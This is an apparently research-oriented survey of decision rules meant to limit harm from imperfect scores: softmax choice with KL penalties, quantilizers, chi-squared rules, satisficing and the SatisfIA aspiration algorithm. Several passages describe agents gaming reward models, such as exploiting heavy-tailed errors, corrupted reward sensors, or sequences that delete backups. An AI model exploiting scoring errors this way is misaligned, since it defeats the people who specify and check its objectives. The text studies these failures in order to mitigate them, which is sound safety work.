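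With heavy-tailed errors, an agent can get an enormous expected score while behaving almost exactly like the base distribution. For example, for a fixed number c, it could choose actions scoring above a huge threshold t in a fraction c/t of cases. This adds about c to the expected score, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The high scores come almost entirely from errors, so the true value is no better than that of the base distribution. The softmax formula also fails under these conditions, because the average of exp(β × u(a)) over the base distribution is infinite for any β above zero. The formula still works for a finite list of candidates, but a single action with an extreme score can receive nearly all the probability.

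Light-tailed errors are far less damaging if they are also independent of the true value. Suppose that, under the base distribution, true values and errors follow bell curves with variances τ² and σ². Softmax choice then raises the average score by β(τ² + σ²), of which βτ² is a gain in true value. The scores are inflated, as under argmax, but a larger β still produces better actions. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with such errors, the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true values have no upper limit.

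Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those for 16,000 texts from a small chat model. A search for text with extremely high scores found little that an agent could exploit. If an agent had produced the best text from that search 1% of the time, its average score would have risen by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. It could gain far more by ordinary means for the same divergence. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of true value, and they warn that future reward models may have heavy-tailed errors.

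When errors do depend on true value, a larger β can make the agent's actions worse. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true value changes direction at most once as β increases, so this value may rise throughout, fall throughout, or do one and then the other.

### The rule as a game against an opponent

Some researchers interpret the entropy term as protection against changes to the reward function. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) study agents that learn to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. They prove that this total equals the lowest expected reward the agent could receive if an opponent could replace the reward function with any other from a certain set.

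The usefulness of this result depends on which rewards are in the set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that, awkwardly, the opponent can only raise rewards. In the worst case, it replaces the reward r(a) with r(a) − ln p(a)/β, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Eysenbach and Levine's version of the result also appears to imply that more entropy can make an agent less robust.

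Brekelmans and colleagues get a more sensible result by penalising KL divergence from a base distribution. With a uniform base, the agent's probabilities are the same as before, but the opponent can now lower some scores if it raises others. If Δ(a) is the amount by which the opponent lowers the score of a, its changes must satisfy

Σ p₀(a) × exp(β × Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

For any such changes, the agent's expected score is at least the original expected score minus D(p‖p₀)/β.

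In the example with scores of 10, 9 and 6, a uniform base and β = 0.5, this guarantees 8.91. The opponent's most damaging move lowers the first score by 1.09 and the second by 0.09, and raises the third by 2.91. All three scores then equal 8.91, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. At β = 2 the guarantee is higher, at 9.51, but it covers smaller changes. The opponent's most damaging move now lowers the top score by only 0.49.

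The result doesn't cover the error that matters most for a screened agent, in which one action is worse than its score and the other scores are accurate. The condition above excludes this case because the opponent lowers one score without raising any other. The expected loss is the probability of that action multiplied by the size of the error. If the action scored 10 is really worth −10, an agent with β = 0.5 gets −2.1 on average, far below 8.91. When the base is uniform, the opponent can't lower any one score by more than ln(N)/β, even if it raises the others without limit. The guarantee also applies only to the average over many draws and doesn't limit how bad a single draw may be.

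A designer can't easily choose which errors the set should contain. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of possible reward functions, an entropy-seeking agent given the right reward function does as well as possible in the worst case. But the paper's method for constructing that function requires the designer to solve the worst-case problem first.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments give more direct support. In one, a simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The standard agent always took the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle. The agent trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes, some of which avoided the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, both agents nearly always succeeded when the hole moved slightly. When the researchers moved the hole 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the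 worst direction, only the entropy-trained agent still succeeded, and neither coped with larger shifts. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus.

Those tests changed the surroundings, whereas Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, changed the reward. They trained agents on a deliberately altered reward and then measured their performance on the true one. On two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot, agents with a moderate entropy bonus did better than agents with no bonus or a large one.

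### Removing and duplicating actions

Under softmax choice, when the screen removes an action, the odds among the remaining actions stay the same, a property known as *Luce's choice axiom*. At β = 0.5, the action scored 9 is 4.5 times as likely as the action scored 6, whether or not the action scored 10 is available. If the screen removes the action scored 10, the other two have probabilities of 82% and 18%.

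The agent can test all the candidates and draw from those that pass, or it can draw one action first, test it, and draw again if it fails. Each action that passes the screen has the same probability of being chosen under either procedure. The second saves work when each test is slow, such as a long physics simulation, but it needs a limit on the number of attempts in case nothing passes.

Removing actions raises the probability of every action that remains, including unsafe ones the screen missed. Suppose a missed unsafe action would have a 5% chance of being chosen from all the candidates. If the screen rejects candidates that together account for half the probability, that chance rises to 10%. A screen that rejects many safe actions can therefore make a harmful choice more likely, even though it lets through no additional unsafe actions.

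Luce's axiom also causes problems when candidates resemble one another, because the formula treats ten slightly different versions of the same movement as ten separate actions. Together, k copies of an action are as likely to be chosen as a single action whose score is ln(k)/β higher. Suppose the generator produces one action scored 10, one scored 9, and ten near-identical versions of an action scored 6. At β = 0.5, the chance that the agent takes some version of the action scored 6 is 46%, compared with 8% if there were only one version. A generator that keeps proposing variants of one dangerous shortcut can give that shortcut a high probability in the same way.

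Whether this is a fault depends on the source of the candidates. If the agent samples them from a trusted base model, frequent repeats show that the base model gives that action a high probability, and the KL version of the rule gives it extra weight for this reason. If they come from a planner or a search for high scores, the number of copies may reflect only how the program works. In that case, the designer could group near-duplicates, draw a group by softmax and pick one action from it. The designer would have to decide which differences matter, since two paths a centimetre apart may be equivalent in an empty room but not if one of them touches a glass.

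### A Boltzmann policy over human power

Heitzig and Potham use softmax choice for an agent whose score is human power itself, measured in bits. If Q(a) is the long-term human power that the agent predicts after action a, the agent takes a with probability proportional to

2^(β × Q(a)).

Heitzig and Potham call this a *Boltzmann policy*, and use 2 in place of e because Q is in bits. At β = 1, an action with one more bit of power than another is twice as likely to be chosen.

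Agents that plan ahead usually discount later results by multiplying them by a factor below one. Suppose two actions differ by 4 points, and a delay cuts both scores to a quarter. The difference falls to 1 point, so the odds between them fall from exp(4β) to exp(β). With a long enough delay, the agent would choose almost at random between preserving human power and destroying it. Heitzig and Potham's Q is a logarithm, so a delay subtracts the same amount from every action's Q and leaves the differences unchanged. The agent is then as reluctant to disempower people in the far future as it is today. This works only when all the options have the same delay. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper achieves the same effect with a power law, which is softmax applied to the logarithm of a quantity.

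Heitzig and Potham's other reason is that they expect both the measure and the agent's model of the world to have faults. A large β makes the agent avoid actions that reduce power according to the measure, while a small β makes it rely less on actions that only seem to increase power. They worry that full maximisation could push aspects of power the measure leaves out into an undesirable state.

The earlier result about wrong scores applies here too. Overstating an action's score by three bits multiplies its odds by 8 at β = 1 and by 64 at β = 2. Power in bits has an upper limit, which is about 20 bits at any one moment for a person with a million possible goals. An error that large would still multiply the odds by about a million at β = 1.

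The rule also gives every action some probability, including actions the agent correctly predicts to be disastrous. Suppose that at each step the agent has one good action and one that would reduce people's power by ten bits. At β = 1, it takes the harmful action about once in 1,025 steps. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 62% chance of doing so at least once. Screening out such actions before the draw would eliminate this risk wherever the agent's predictions are right.

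## Quantile choice: a random pick from the top fraction

Under softmax choice, an action can get nearly all the probability if its score is overestimated by enough. A *quantilizer* prevents this by using scores only to rank the actions. It draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution p₀, which might describe what a trusted human would do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, introduced the rule in 2015. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

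The agent chooses in three steps:

1. Rank the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities p₀(a), until the total reaches q.
3. Draw one of the actions counted so far, each with probability p₀(a)/q.

If the last action would take the total past q, only part of its probability counts. Suppose ten actions have scores from 1 to 10 and a base probability of 10% each. At q = 0.25, the agent takes the actions scored 10 and 9 with probability 40% each and the action scored 8 with probability 20%. At q = 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches argmax over the actions with nonzero probability under p₀.

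At q = 0.5, the agent draws evenly from the top five actions and gets 8 on average if the scores are right. If the action scored 10 is really worth −10, it averages 4. Softmax with β = 0.2 does worse in both cases, averaging 7.0 and 2.9. If the bad action scored 30 instead of 10, softmax would take it 94% of the time, but the quantilizer would still take it only 20%.

### The limit on hidden harm

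A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This follows from the third step, which gives each action in the top fraction a probability of p₀(a)/q, or less if it is the last one counted. Actions further down the ranking get zero.

Let c(a) be the *hidden cost* of an action, meaning any harm that its score leaves out. It is zero for harmless actions and never negative. An agent that simply followed the base distribution would have an expected hidden cost of C = Σ p₀(a) c(a). If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, its expected hidden cost is

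Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (p₀(a)/q) c(a) = C/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This holds regardless of which actions are harmful, how large the errors are, or whether harmful actions tend to score highly. The same limit applies to the chance of an accident. If a human would take an unsafe action once in 1,000 choices, a 0.1-quantilizer that uses the human as its base would take one at most once in 100.

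The limit can't be lower without further assumptions. In the earlier example, an adversary subtracts 20 from one of ten equally likely actions, so C is 2. The best defence was an even draw over the top six, which is a 0.6-quantilizer. The limit is then 2/0.6 ≈ 3.3, and the adversary causes exactly that expected loss by subtracting 20 from any one of the six.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score among all rules that keep the expected hidden cost to C/q or less, whatever the costs turn out to be. Suppose that only one action, a, has a hidden cost. To stay within the bound, the agent must take a with probability p₀(a)/q or less. Since any action could be the costly one, this limit must hold for every action. The agent therefore does best by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities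 add up to 1.

A rule that breaks this limit for even one action has a weaker guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that in the worst case the hidden harm falls on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor. If a rule makes one action 50 times as likely and leaves the others nearly unchanged, its guarantee is no better than that of a 0.02-quantilizer. An agent that always takes one action does badly by this standard. Some agents add a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and take the action with the highest total. If a human would take that action once in a million choices, the agent makes it a million times as likely.

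### What the limit does not ensure

A limit on harm does not mean that the agent achieves anything. Kwa and colleagues study how the average true value of actions that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, which is the same as making q smaller. They assume that errors are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values are much less so, the average true value falls back to that of the base distribution, because the highest scorers are ordinary actions with enormous errors. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

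With heavy-tailed errors, a moderate q can do better than a very small one. A designer who knows that extreme scores are mostly errors could also discard the top of the ranking. An agent that skips the top 1% and draws from the next 9% makes no action more than 1/0.09 ≈ 11 times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with 10 times for the whole top 10%, so the limit on harm hardly changes. Taylor's rule keeps the top 1% because its guarantee doesn't depend on knowing where the errors are.

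### Choosing from a sample

An agent can quantilize without knowing any base probabilities, as long as it can sample from p₀. It draws N candidates, keeps the m with the highest scores and picks one of those uniformly at random. This approximates a quantilizer with q = m/N.

The limit holds exactly even for a small sample. On average, action a appears N × p₀(a) times among the candidates. The agent picks each appearance with probability at most 1/m, so it takes action a with probability at most (N/m) × p₀(a).

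A small sample lowers the expected score. A true 0.1-quantilizer picks an action at the 95th percentile of the base distribution on average. Picking at random from the best 10 of 100 candidates lowers that average to 94.6, and taking the best of 10 lowers it to 90.9. Taking the best of N candidates (*best-of-N*) is the case m = 1, so it makes no action more than N times as likely as the base distribution does. Generating more candidates weakens this limit for best-of-N, but not for a quantilizer whose m grows in proportion.

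### How screening changes the limit

Suppose the agent screens the actions first and then quantilizes over those that pass. Let s be the share of base probability on the actions that pass. Removing the others multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/s, and quantilizing can then multiply it by up to 1/q. An action can therefore become up to 1/(sq) times as likely as it was under the original base distribution, instead of up to 1/q times.

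Only the actions that pass can do any harm, however. If they account for C_S of the original expected hidden cost C, the screened agent's expected hidden cost is at most

C_S/(sq).

For example, suppose half the base probability passes the screen, the screen removes 90% of the expected harm, and q = 0.1. The limit is then 0.1C/(0.5 × 0.1) = 2C, compared with 10C without the screen.

A screen can also weaken the guarantee. If it rejects half the base probability but none of the harmful actions, the limit doubles to 20C. A screen that rejects actions at random leaves the limit at 10C on average. Screening helps if the share of harm that passes is smaller than the share of probability that passes.

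The designer can avoid the extra factor of 1/s by drawing from a larger fraction of the survivors. In the first example, the top 10% of survivors make up 5% of the base distribution. If the agent draws from the top 20% of survivors instead, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The limit on harm then falls from 2C to C, but the average score also falls. An agent that works from a sample gets the same protection by fixing m in advance, however many candidates pass.

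If s is smaller than q, this adjustment is impossible, because even drawing evenly from all the survivors makes them more than 1/q times as likely. The agent should then use its fallback, even though some candidates have passed. This would help when every candidate is dangerous and an imperfect screen passes a few of them, as could happen with Bolla's simulated robot arm.

Quantilizing also limits the harm from missed unsafe actions when the agent considers many candidates. In the earlier example, one survivor in 91 is unsafe. If missed unsafe actions always outscore safe ones, argmax has a 63% chance of picking one when there are 100 candidates, and is almost certain to pick one when there are 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 10/91, or 11%, chance in both cases.

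This holds even if one mistake corrupts both the screen and the scores, for example when a simulator has a glass in the wrong place. A human who can see the glass would almost never take a path through it, so a quantilizer whose base distribution is the human's behavior rarely takes that path either.

### Hidden benefits

The limit C/q counts only harms. People may find it easier to judge whether a base distribution works out well overall, with harms and benefits offsetting each other. Carey analyses this case by writing an action's true value as its score plus a *hidden reward*, which may be positive or negative. The agent knows only that hidden rewards average at least −k under the base distribution. Carey reasons that a teacher may leave something out of the score, but must then show it in the demonstrations.

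Whether quantilizing is the best rule depends on how good or bad hidden rewards can be. In the table, E_Q and E_p₀ are averages under the quantilizer and the base distribution.

| Possible hidden rewards | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | E_Q[u] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Argmax or copying the base, whichever guarantees more | max u − c, or E_p₀[u] − k |
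| No limit in either direction | Copying the base | E_p₀[u] − k |

If c = 0, so that no action is better than its score, the first row gives Taylor's result with k in place of C. The extra term matters when there are hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of a human's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and 1% have a hidden cost of 100. These nearly cancel out, so k is only 0.01. If the harmful actions score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer picks them 10% of the time, and its average hidden reward is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, which is exactly the guaranteed minimum for c = 1.

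If hidden benefits have no limit, the base distribution may contain disasters offset by equally large benefits. A quantilizer could make the disasters more common and drop the benefits. Copying the base distribution avoids this because it keeps both in their original proportions. When losses are limited to c, argmax also has a guarantee that it will lose no more than c.

In its summary, MIRI acknowledges a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor's inequality still holds in the example above because it measures harm separately. The base distribution has C = 1, and the quantilizer's expected harm is 10. But a designer who looks only at average results will greatly underestimate C.

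Whether hidden benefits are limited depends on the task. A robot that fetches a cup can't do much better than fetch the cup, but it can break things or hurt someone. For a system that advises a government, both the hidden benefits and the hidden harms could be very large. In Carey's experiments, quantilizers did better than maximisers even without a guarantee, which suggests the rule can be useful outside the conditions of the theorem.

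### The need for a safe base distribution

The guarantee is a multiple of C, so it is weaker when the base distribution is riskier. If a human causes a serious accident once in 1,000 choices, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one once in 10. A quantilizer can also turn occasional small lapses into the norm. Suppose a robot operator usually checks that nobody is behind the robot before reversing it, but skips the check 5% of the time. If the score rewards speed, the actions without a check may be exactly the top 5%, in which case a 0.05-quantilizer will never check.

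A base distribution can also be safe but useless. If a human would find a good solution once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000. A quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million to find it reliably, which would raise the limit on hidden cost to a million times C.

In practice, the base distribution is usually a model trained to imitate people. If the model takes an action r times as often as people do, the quantilizer can take it up to r/q times as often. If the model sometimes takes an action that no human would take, the human safety record implies no limit for that action. Carey notes the same problem for quantilizers that learn from demonstrations, because they only approximate the base distribution and the top fraction. The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, calls the quantilizer "more of a theoretical tool"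 than a design engineers could build.

An even draw over a list of actions can be a poor base distribution, because many of the actions may lead to the same mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two places an agent can go. In one, it gets a real reward of slightly less than 1. In the other, a faulty sensor shows a reward of 1, but the real reward is 0. One action leads to the good place and all the others to the faulty one. With many actions, softmax nearly always goes to the faulty place, and so would a quantilizer that ranked the actions and drew from the top half. The paper's agent instead draws at random from the places with a high observed reward, so it goes to each place half the time.

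They also prove a guarantee for this kind of agent when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, high rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. The agent draws evenly from all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states have a faulty reward, the best threshold is about 0.97, and the agent's average true reward is at least 0.94. More generally, if a share ε of states is faulty, the threshold is 1 − √ε. At least a share √ε of all states has an observed reward above this threshold, so at most a share √ε of the states in the draw is faulty.

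### Repeated choices

Limiting the risk of each draw does not keep the total risk low when an agent makes many draws. If a human takes an unsafe action once in 1,000 choices, a 0.1-quantilizer may do so as often as once in 100. At that rate, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 independent choices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, compared with about 10% for the human.

This example assumes that each choice is harmful or harmless on its own. If the harms also add up, and earlier choices don't affect which situations arise later, the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the human's. The increase can be much greater when harm depends on a combination of choices, because quantilizing T choices separately can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely.

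Suppose an agent enters 20 commands, choosing each time between two that a human would use equally often. One particular sequence deletes all the backups, and a human would enter it by chance about once in a million attempts. If the next command in that sequence has the higher score at every step, an agent with q = 0.5 enters the full sequence every time. Each command is only twice as likely as it would be for a human, but the full sequence is 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000 times as likely.

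A designer could preserve an overall limit by using a larger q at every step. For a limit of 10 over 100 choices, q would have to be 0.1^(1/100) ≈ 0.977. At each step, the agent would discard only the worst 2.3% of the base distribution, so it would behave almost exactly like a human.

Another remedy is to quantilize complete plans. The agent samples plans for the whole task from the base distribution, ranks them and draws one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however many steps it has. This can also give slightly higher scores under the same limit. Suppose two independent choices each have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the designer wants no pair of actions to become more than 50 times as likely. Quantilizing the pairs with q = 0.02 gives an average total of 1.867, while quantilizing each choice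 with q = √0.02 ≈ 0.14 gives 1.859.

Choosing among complete plans protects against rare bad combinations of steps, but it also makes the agent unlikely to pick rare good ones. If a task needs 20 correct steps and a human would get each one right half the time, only about one plan in a million succeeds. A 0.1-quantilizer over plans would succeed at most about once in 100,000 attempts, whereas an agent that quantilized each step with q = 0.5 could succeed every time. The agent also has to predict how the world will respond to each plan, which gets harder as plans get longer.

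### Other ways to measure departure from the base

Both softmax and quantilizing maximise the expected score while limiting how far the agent departs from the base distribution, but they measure the departure differently. Let R(a) = p(a)/p₀(a), where p(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a and p₀(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution. A quantilizer limits the largest R(a), while softmax limits the KL divergence, which is the average of ln R(a) over the agent's choices. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that softmax is the only rule that maximises expected score minus a KL penalty.

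A third measure is the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ p₀(a) × (R(a) − 1)².

If the agent maximises its expected score minus χ²/(2β), its probabilities are

p(a) = p₀(a) × max(0, β × (u(a) − λ)),

where λ is the threshold that makes them add up to 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this rule to choose among a language model's answers. An action that scores below λ has no chance of selection. Above λ, R(a) rises in a straight line with the score, so the rule acts as a ramp. Under softmax it rises exponentially, and under a quantilizer it jumps from 0 to 1/q and stays there.

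Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give a formula that covers many such measures. The penalty is the average of f(R(a)) under the base distribution, divided by β, where f is a convex function. For the best rule, the slope of f at R(a) equals β × (u(a) − λ). For KL divergence, the slope is a logarithm plus a constant, so R(a) is an exponential function of the score. For chi-squared, the slope is a linear function of R(a). Wu and colleagues' formula excludes rules that give some actions zero probability. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives a version that allows them, so it covers the ramp.

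A quantilizer corresponds to a penalty that is zero if R(a) is at most 1/q and infinite otherwise. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024), an economics paper, studies people who believe what they would like to be true, subject to a yes-or-no penalty for straying from their prior beliefs. It links this penalty to the average of the top fraction of outcomes, and a quantilizer's expected score is the same kind of average.

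The choice of measure matters most for rare actions. A 0.1-quantilizer has a largest R(a) of 10, a KL divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and a χ² of 9. The table shows the highest probability that an agent could give a dangerous action when each of these figures is used alone as the limit and the action's probability under the base distribution is one in a million.

| Limit | Best rule | Highest probability of the dangerous action |
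|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2.3 | Softmax | 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | Ramp | 0.3% |
| Largest R(a) of 10 | Quantilizer | 0.001% |

The three rules also differ on the ten actions scored from 1 to 10, as the next table shows. Each rule's parameter is set so that its expected score is 8. The last column keeps the same parameter but raises the top action's score to 30.

| Rule | Chance of taking the top action | Expected true value if that action is worth −10 | Chance of taking it if it scores 30 |
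|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.37 | 31% | 1.7 | 99.9% |
| Ramp, β = 0.36 | 25% | 3.0 | 84% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 20% | 4.0 | 20% |

The quantilizer is the least affected by a wrong score, but it also benefits least from an outstanding action. Even if the score of 30 is right, the quantilizer picks a different action four times out of five.

A guarantee for the ramp needs more information about the errors than Taylor's does. Let M be the average squared hidden cost under the base distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the agent's expected hidden cost is at most √((1 + χ²) × M). For a quantilizer, 1 + χ² is 1/q, so this limit becomes √(M/q), while Taylor's is C/q. The limit based on squares is more useful against widespread small errors, but Taylor's is more useful against rare disasters. If every action has a hidden cost of 0.5 and q = 0.01, the limit based on squares is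 5 and Taylor's is 50. If instead one action in 1,000 has a hidden cost of 100 and the others have none, the limit based on squares is about 32 and Taylor's is 10.

Huang and colleagues measure scoring errors by their average square. They prove that, with a suitable β, the ramp's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any rule could have. Softmax can fail to match this whatever its β. The ramp also needs fewer samples. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 10, the ramp makes no answer more than 11 times as likely as under the base model, while softmax can make one about 22,000 times as likely. If an agent samples answers from the base model and accepts them at the right rate, the number of samples it needs is roughly proportional to these factors.

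*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the chi-squared divergence to agents that make many choices in a row. It compares how often the agent and the base policy visit each state and take each action there, because small changes in an agent's actions can lead it to very different states. If scores and true values are correlated under the base policy, limiting this divergence puts a lower bound on the change in true value.

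For a single choice, let r be the correlation, and measure scores and true values in standard deviations of the base distribution. If the agent's average score is g above the base average, its average true value is above the base average by at least

r × g − √((1 − r²) × χ²).

If scores follow a bell curve, a 0.1-quantilizer has g = 1.75 and χ² = 9. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula guarantees a true value at least 0.27 standard deviations above the base distribution's. At 0.8, it gives −0.4, so the agent could do worse than the human it started from.

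## Aspiration-based choice: aiming for enough instead of the most

Softmax choice and quantilizing both favour high scores, although they limit how strongly. An aspiration-based agent instead aims for a particular result and counts both overshooting and falling short as misses. The idea grew out of *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), describes someone selling a house who would be satisfied with any price over $15,000, the seller's *aspiration level*. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, so a simple rule is to take the first satisfactory one. Simon suggests that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

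Simon wanted to describe how people with limited information and computing ability choose, not to make choices safer. In two chess positions he analysed, the next sixteen moves could be played in about 10²⁴ ways, but looking for a good move instead of the best one left fewer than 100 lines to examine. Satisficing can also be a way to maximise. For example, a seller who knew how likely each future offer was could calculate the acceptance price that gives the highest expected sale price, then take the first offer above it.

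### Three uses of an aspiration level

In the example of ten actions with scores from 1 to 10, suppose the aspiration level is 8. The agent could use it in three ways:

- take the first action it finds with a score of at least 8
- draw at random from all the actions with a score of at least 8
- aim for an expected score of exactly 8.

If the agent takes the first satisfactory action, the result depends on the order of its search. An agent that happens to examine the action scored 10 first will always take it. Some versions of the rule maximise by design. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, describe a standard version for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent tries actions at random until at least one has an average reward above the aspiration level, then takes the one with the highest average. They also note that satisficing is the same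 as optimising if the aspiration level lies between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions.

An agent that draws at random from the satisfactory actions takes each of the top three a third of the time. If the action scored 10 is really worth −10, the agent averages 2.3. This method is like quantilizing with an even base distribution, except that the fraction q depends on how many actions reach the threshold. At a threshold of 9.5, only the top action qualifies, so the agent always takes it.

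An agent that aims for an expected score of exactly 8 can't always take the action scored 10, because its expected score would then be 10. More generally, any target below the highest achievable value rules out maximising. The agent may still take the top action some of the time. The most it can do so is 7/9, or 78%, by taking the action scored 1 otherwise. In general, if the lowest score is m and the target is e, the agent can take an action that scores above e with probability at most

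(e − m) / (u(a) − m).

This limit gets tighter as the score gets more extreme. If the action scored 10 had a score of 30 instead, the agent could take it at most 24% of the time, whereas softmax with β = 0.2 would take it 94% of the time. But a target doesn't protect against a bad action with an ordinary score. The agent can take an action scored 8 every time, and if that action's true value is −10, the agent gets −10 every time.

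A modest target also weakens the winner's curse. Suppose, as in the earlier bell-curve example, that half of a score's distance from the mean is error. If the mean is 5, an agent that aims for 8 gets 6.5 on average, while an agent that aims for 5 gets 5.

### Thresholds on results and on averages

In a 1953 draft of the same paper, Simon lists a rule that accepts an option if its *expected* pay-off is high enough. Requiring the actual pay-off to be high enough can lead to a different choice. For example, an option that always yields 8 never reaches a threshold of 9, while one that yields 10 with a 20% chance and nothing otherwise sometimes does, although it yields only 2 on average.

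*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies agents that learn by imitating their own successes. In a simulated choice among 100 options with random rewards, the agent did better on the true objective when only rewards above a moderately high threshold counted as successes. Raising the threshold beyond a certain point favoured options with poor average rewards but occasional very high ones.

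Tamatsukuri and Takahashi propose a rule that is more careful about lucky results. The agent takes the action with the highest value of n × (average reward − aspiration level), where n is the number of times it has tried the action. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.3, one action has averaged 0.4 over seven tries, and another has averaged 0.6 over two. Their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent takes the first, which it has tried more often. If neither action had reached the aspiration level, the rule would tend to favour the one with fewer tries, which the agent knows less about.

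Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if some actions really are above the aspiration level, the agent eventually settles on one of them. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which studies the same rule, reports that the agent never settles if no action is above the level. In its simulations, adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced the loss.

### The SatisfIA algorithm

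The SatisfIA project builds agents that aim for a target in expectation, meaning on average over the possible outcomes. Its researchers doubt that anyone can write an objective function that would be safe to maximise. They want people to write the agent's decision rule rather than have it emerge from training, and they assume the agent already has a good model of the world. They describe the work as exploratory.

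The agent's task involves a *metric*, such as the number of apples in a house or the average temperature of the Earth. Unlike a score, a metric isn't necessarily better when it's higher. The *total* is the sum of all changes in the metric during the task, and the agent tries to make the expected total equal to a target. For example, a household that eats about 21 apples a week, wants five in reserve and has x left could send its robot out with a target of 21 + (5 − x). The robot may bring back too many or too few apples on a given trip, but these differences roughly cancel out over many weeks.

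Before it starts, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve from each state of the world. These two numbers are the state's *feasibility interval*. Each action in each state also has one. At every step, the agent then does the following:

1. It gives each action an *action-aspiration*, which is the value in that action's feasibility interval closest to the current target e.
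2. It picks an *under-achieving* action a⁻, whose action-aspiration e⁻ is at most e, and an *over-achieving* action a⁺, whose action-aspiration e⁺ is at least e.
3. It takes a⁺ with probability p = (e − e⁻)/(e⁺ − e⁻), and a⁻ otherwise. If e⁻ and e⁺ are equal, any probability will do.
4. It observes the new state and sets a new target, which has the same relative position in the new state's interval as the action-aspiration had in the action's interval.

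SatisfIA illustrates this with a shopping trip. The agent starts at home and can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Walking always gets it to the market in time. Public transport gets it there in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. At the market, the agent can buy three or six apples. Its target is 2.5 apples.

| Action | Feasibility interval | Action-aspiration |
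|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. It walks with probability (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6 and stays at home with probability 1/6. If it walks, its new target at the market is 3, so it buys three apples. On average it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples.

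If the agent instead picks public transport as the over-achieving action, p is 1, because that action's aspiration already equals the target of 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the agent reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. Since it reaches the market only two times out of three, the average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

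### The guarantee and its conditions

The project's researchers prove that the expected total exactly equals the target if the target lies in the starting state's feasibility interval and the world model correctly predicts the effects of actions. They work backwards from the end of the task. The choice of p makes the two action-aspirations average to e. The fourth step also preserves this average, because each end of an action's interval equals the expected change in the metric plus the average of the corresponding ends of the possible next states' intervals.

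If the model is wrong, the agent can miss its target by a lot. For example, if public transport really arrives in time on only a third of trips, the agent that uses it gets 1.25 apples on average, half its target. The basic algorithm also doesn't correct for surprises in the metric. In a longer task, if a merchant handed over two apples when the model predicted three, the agent would not buy an extra one later.

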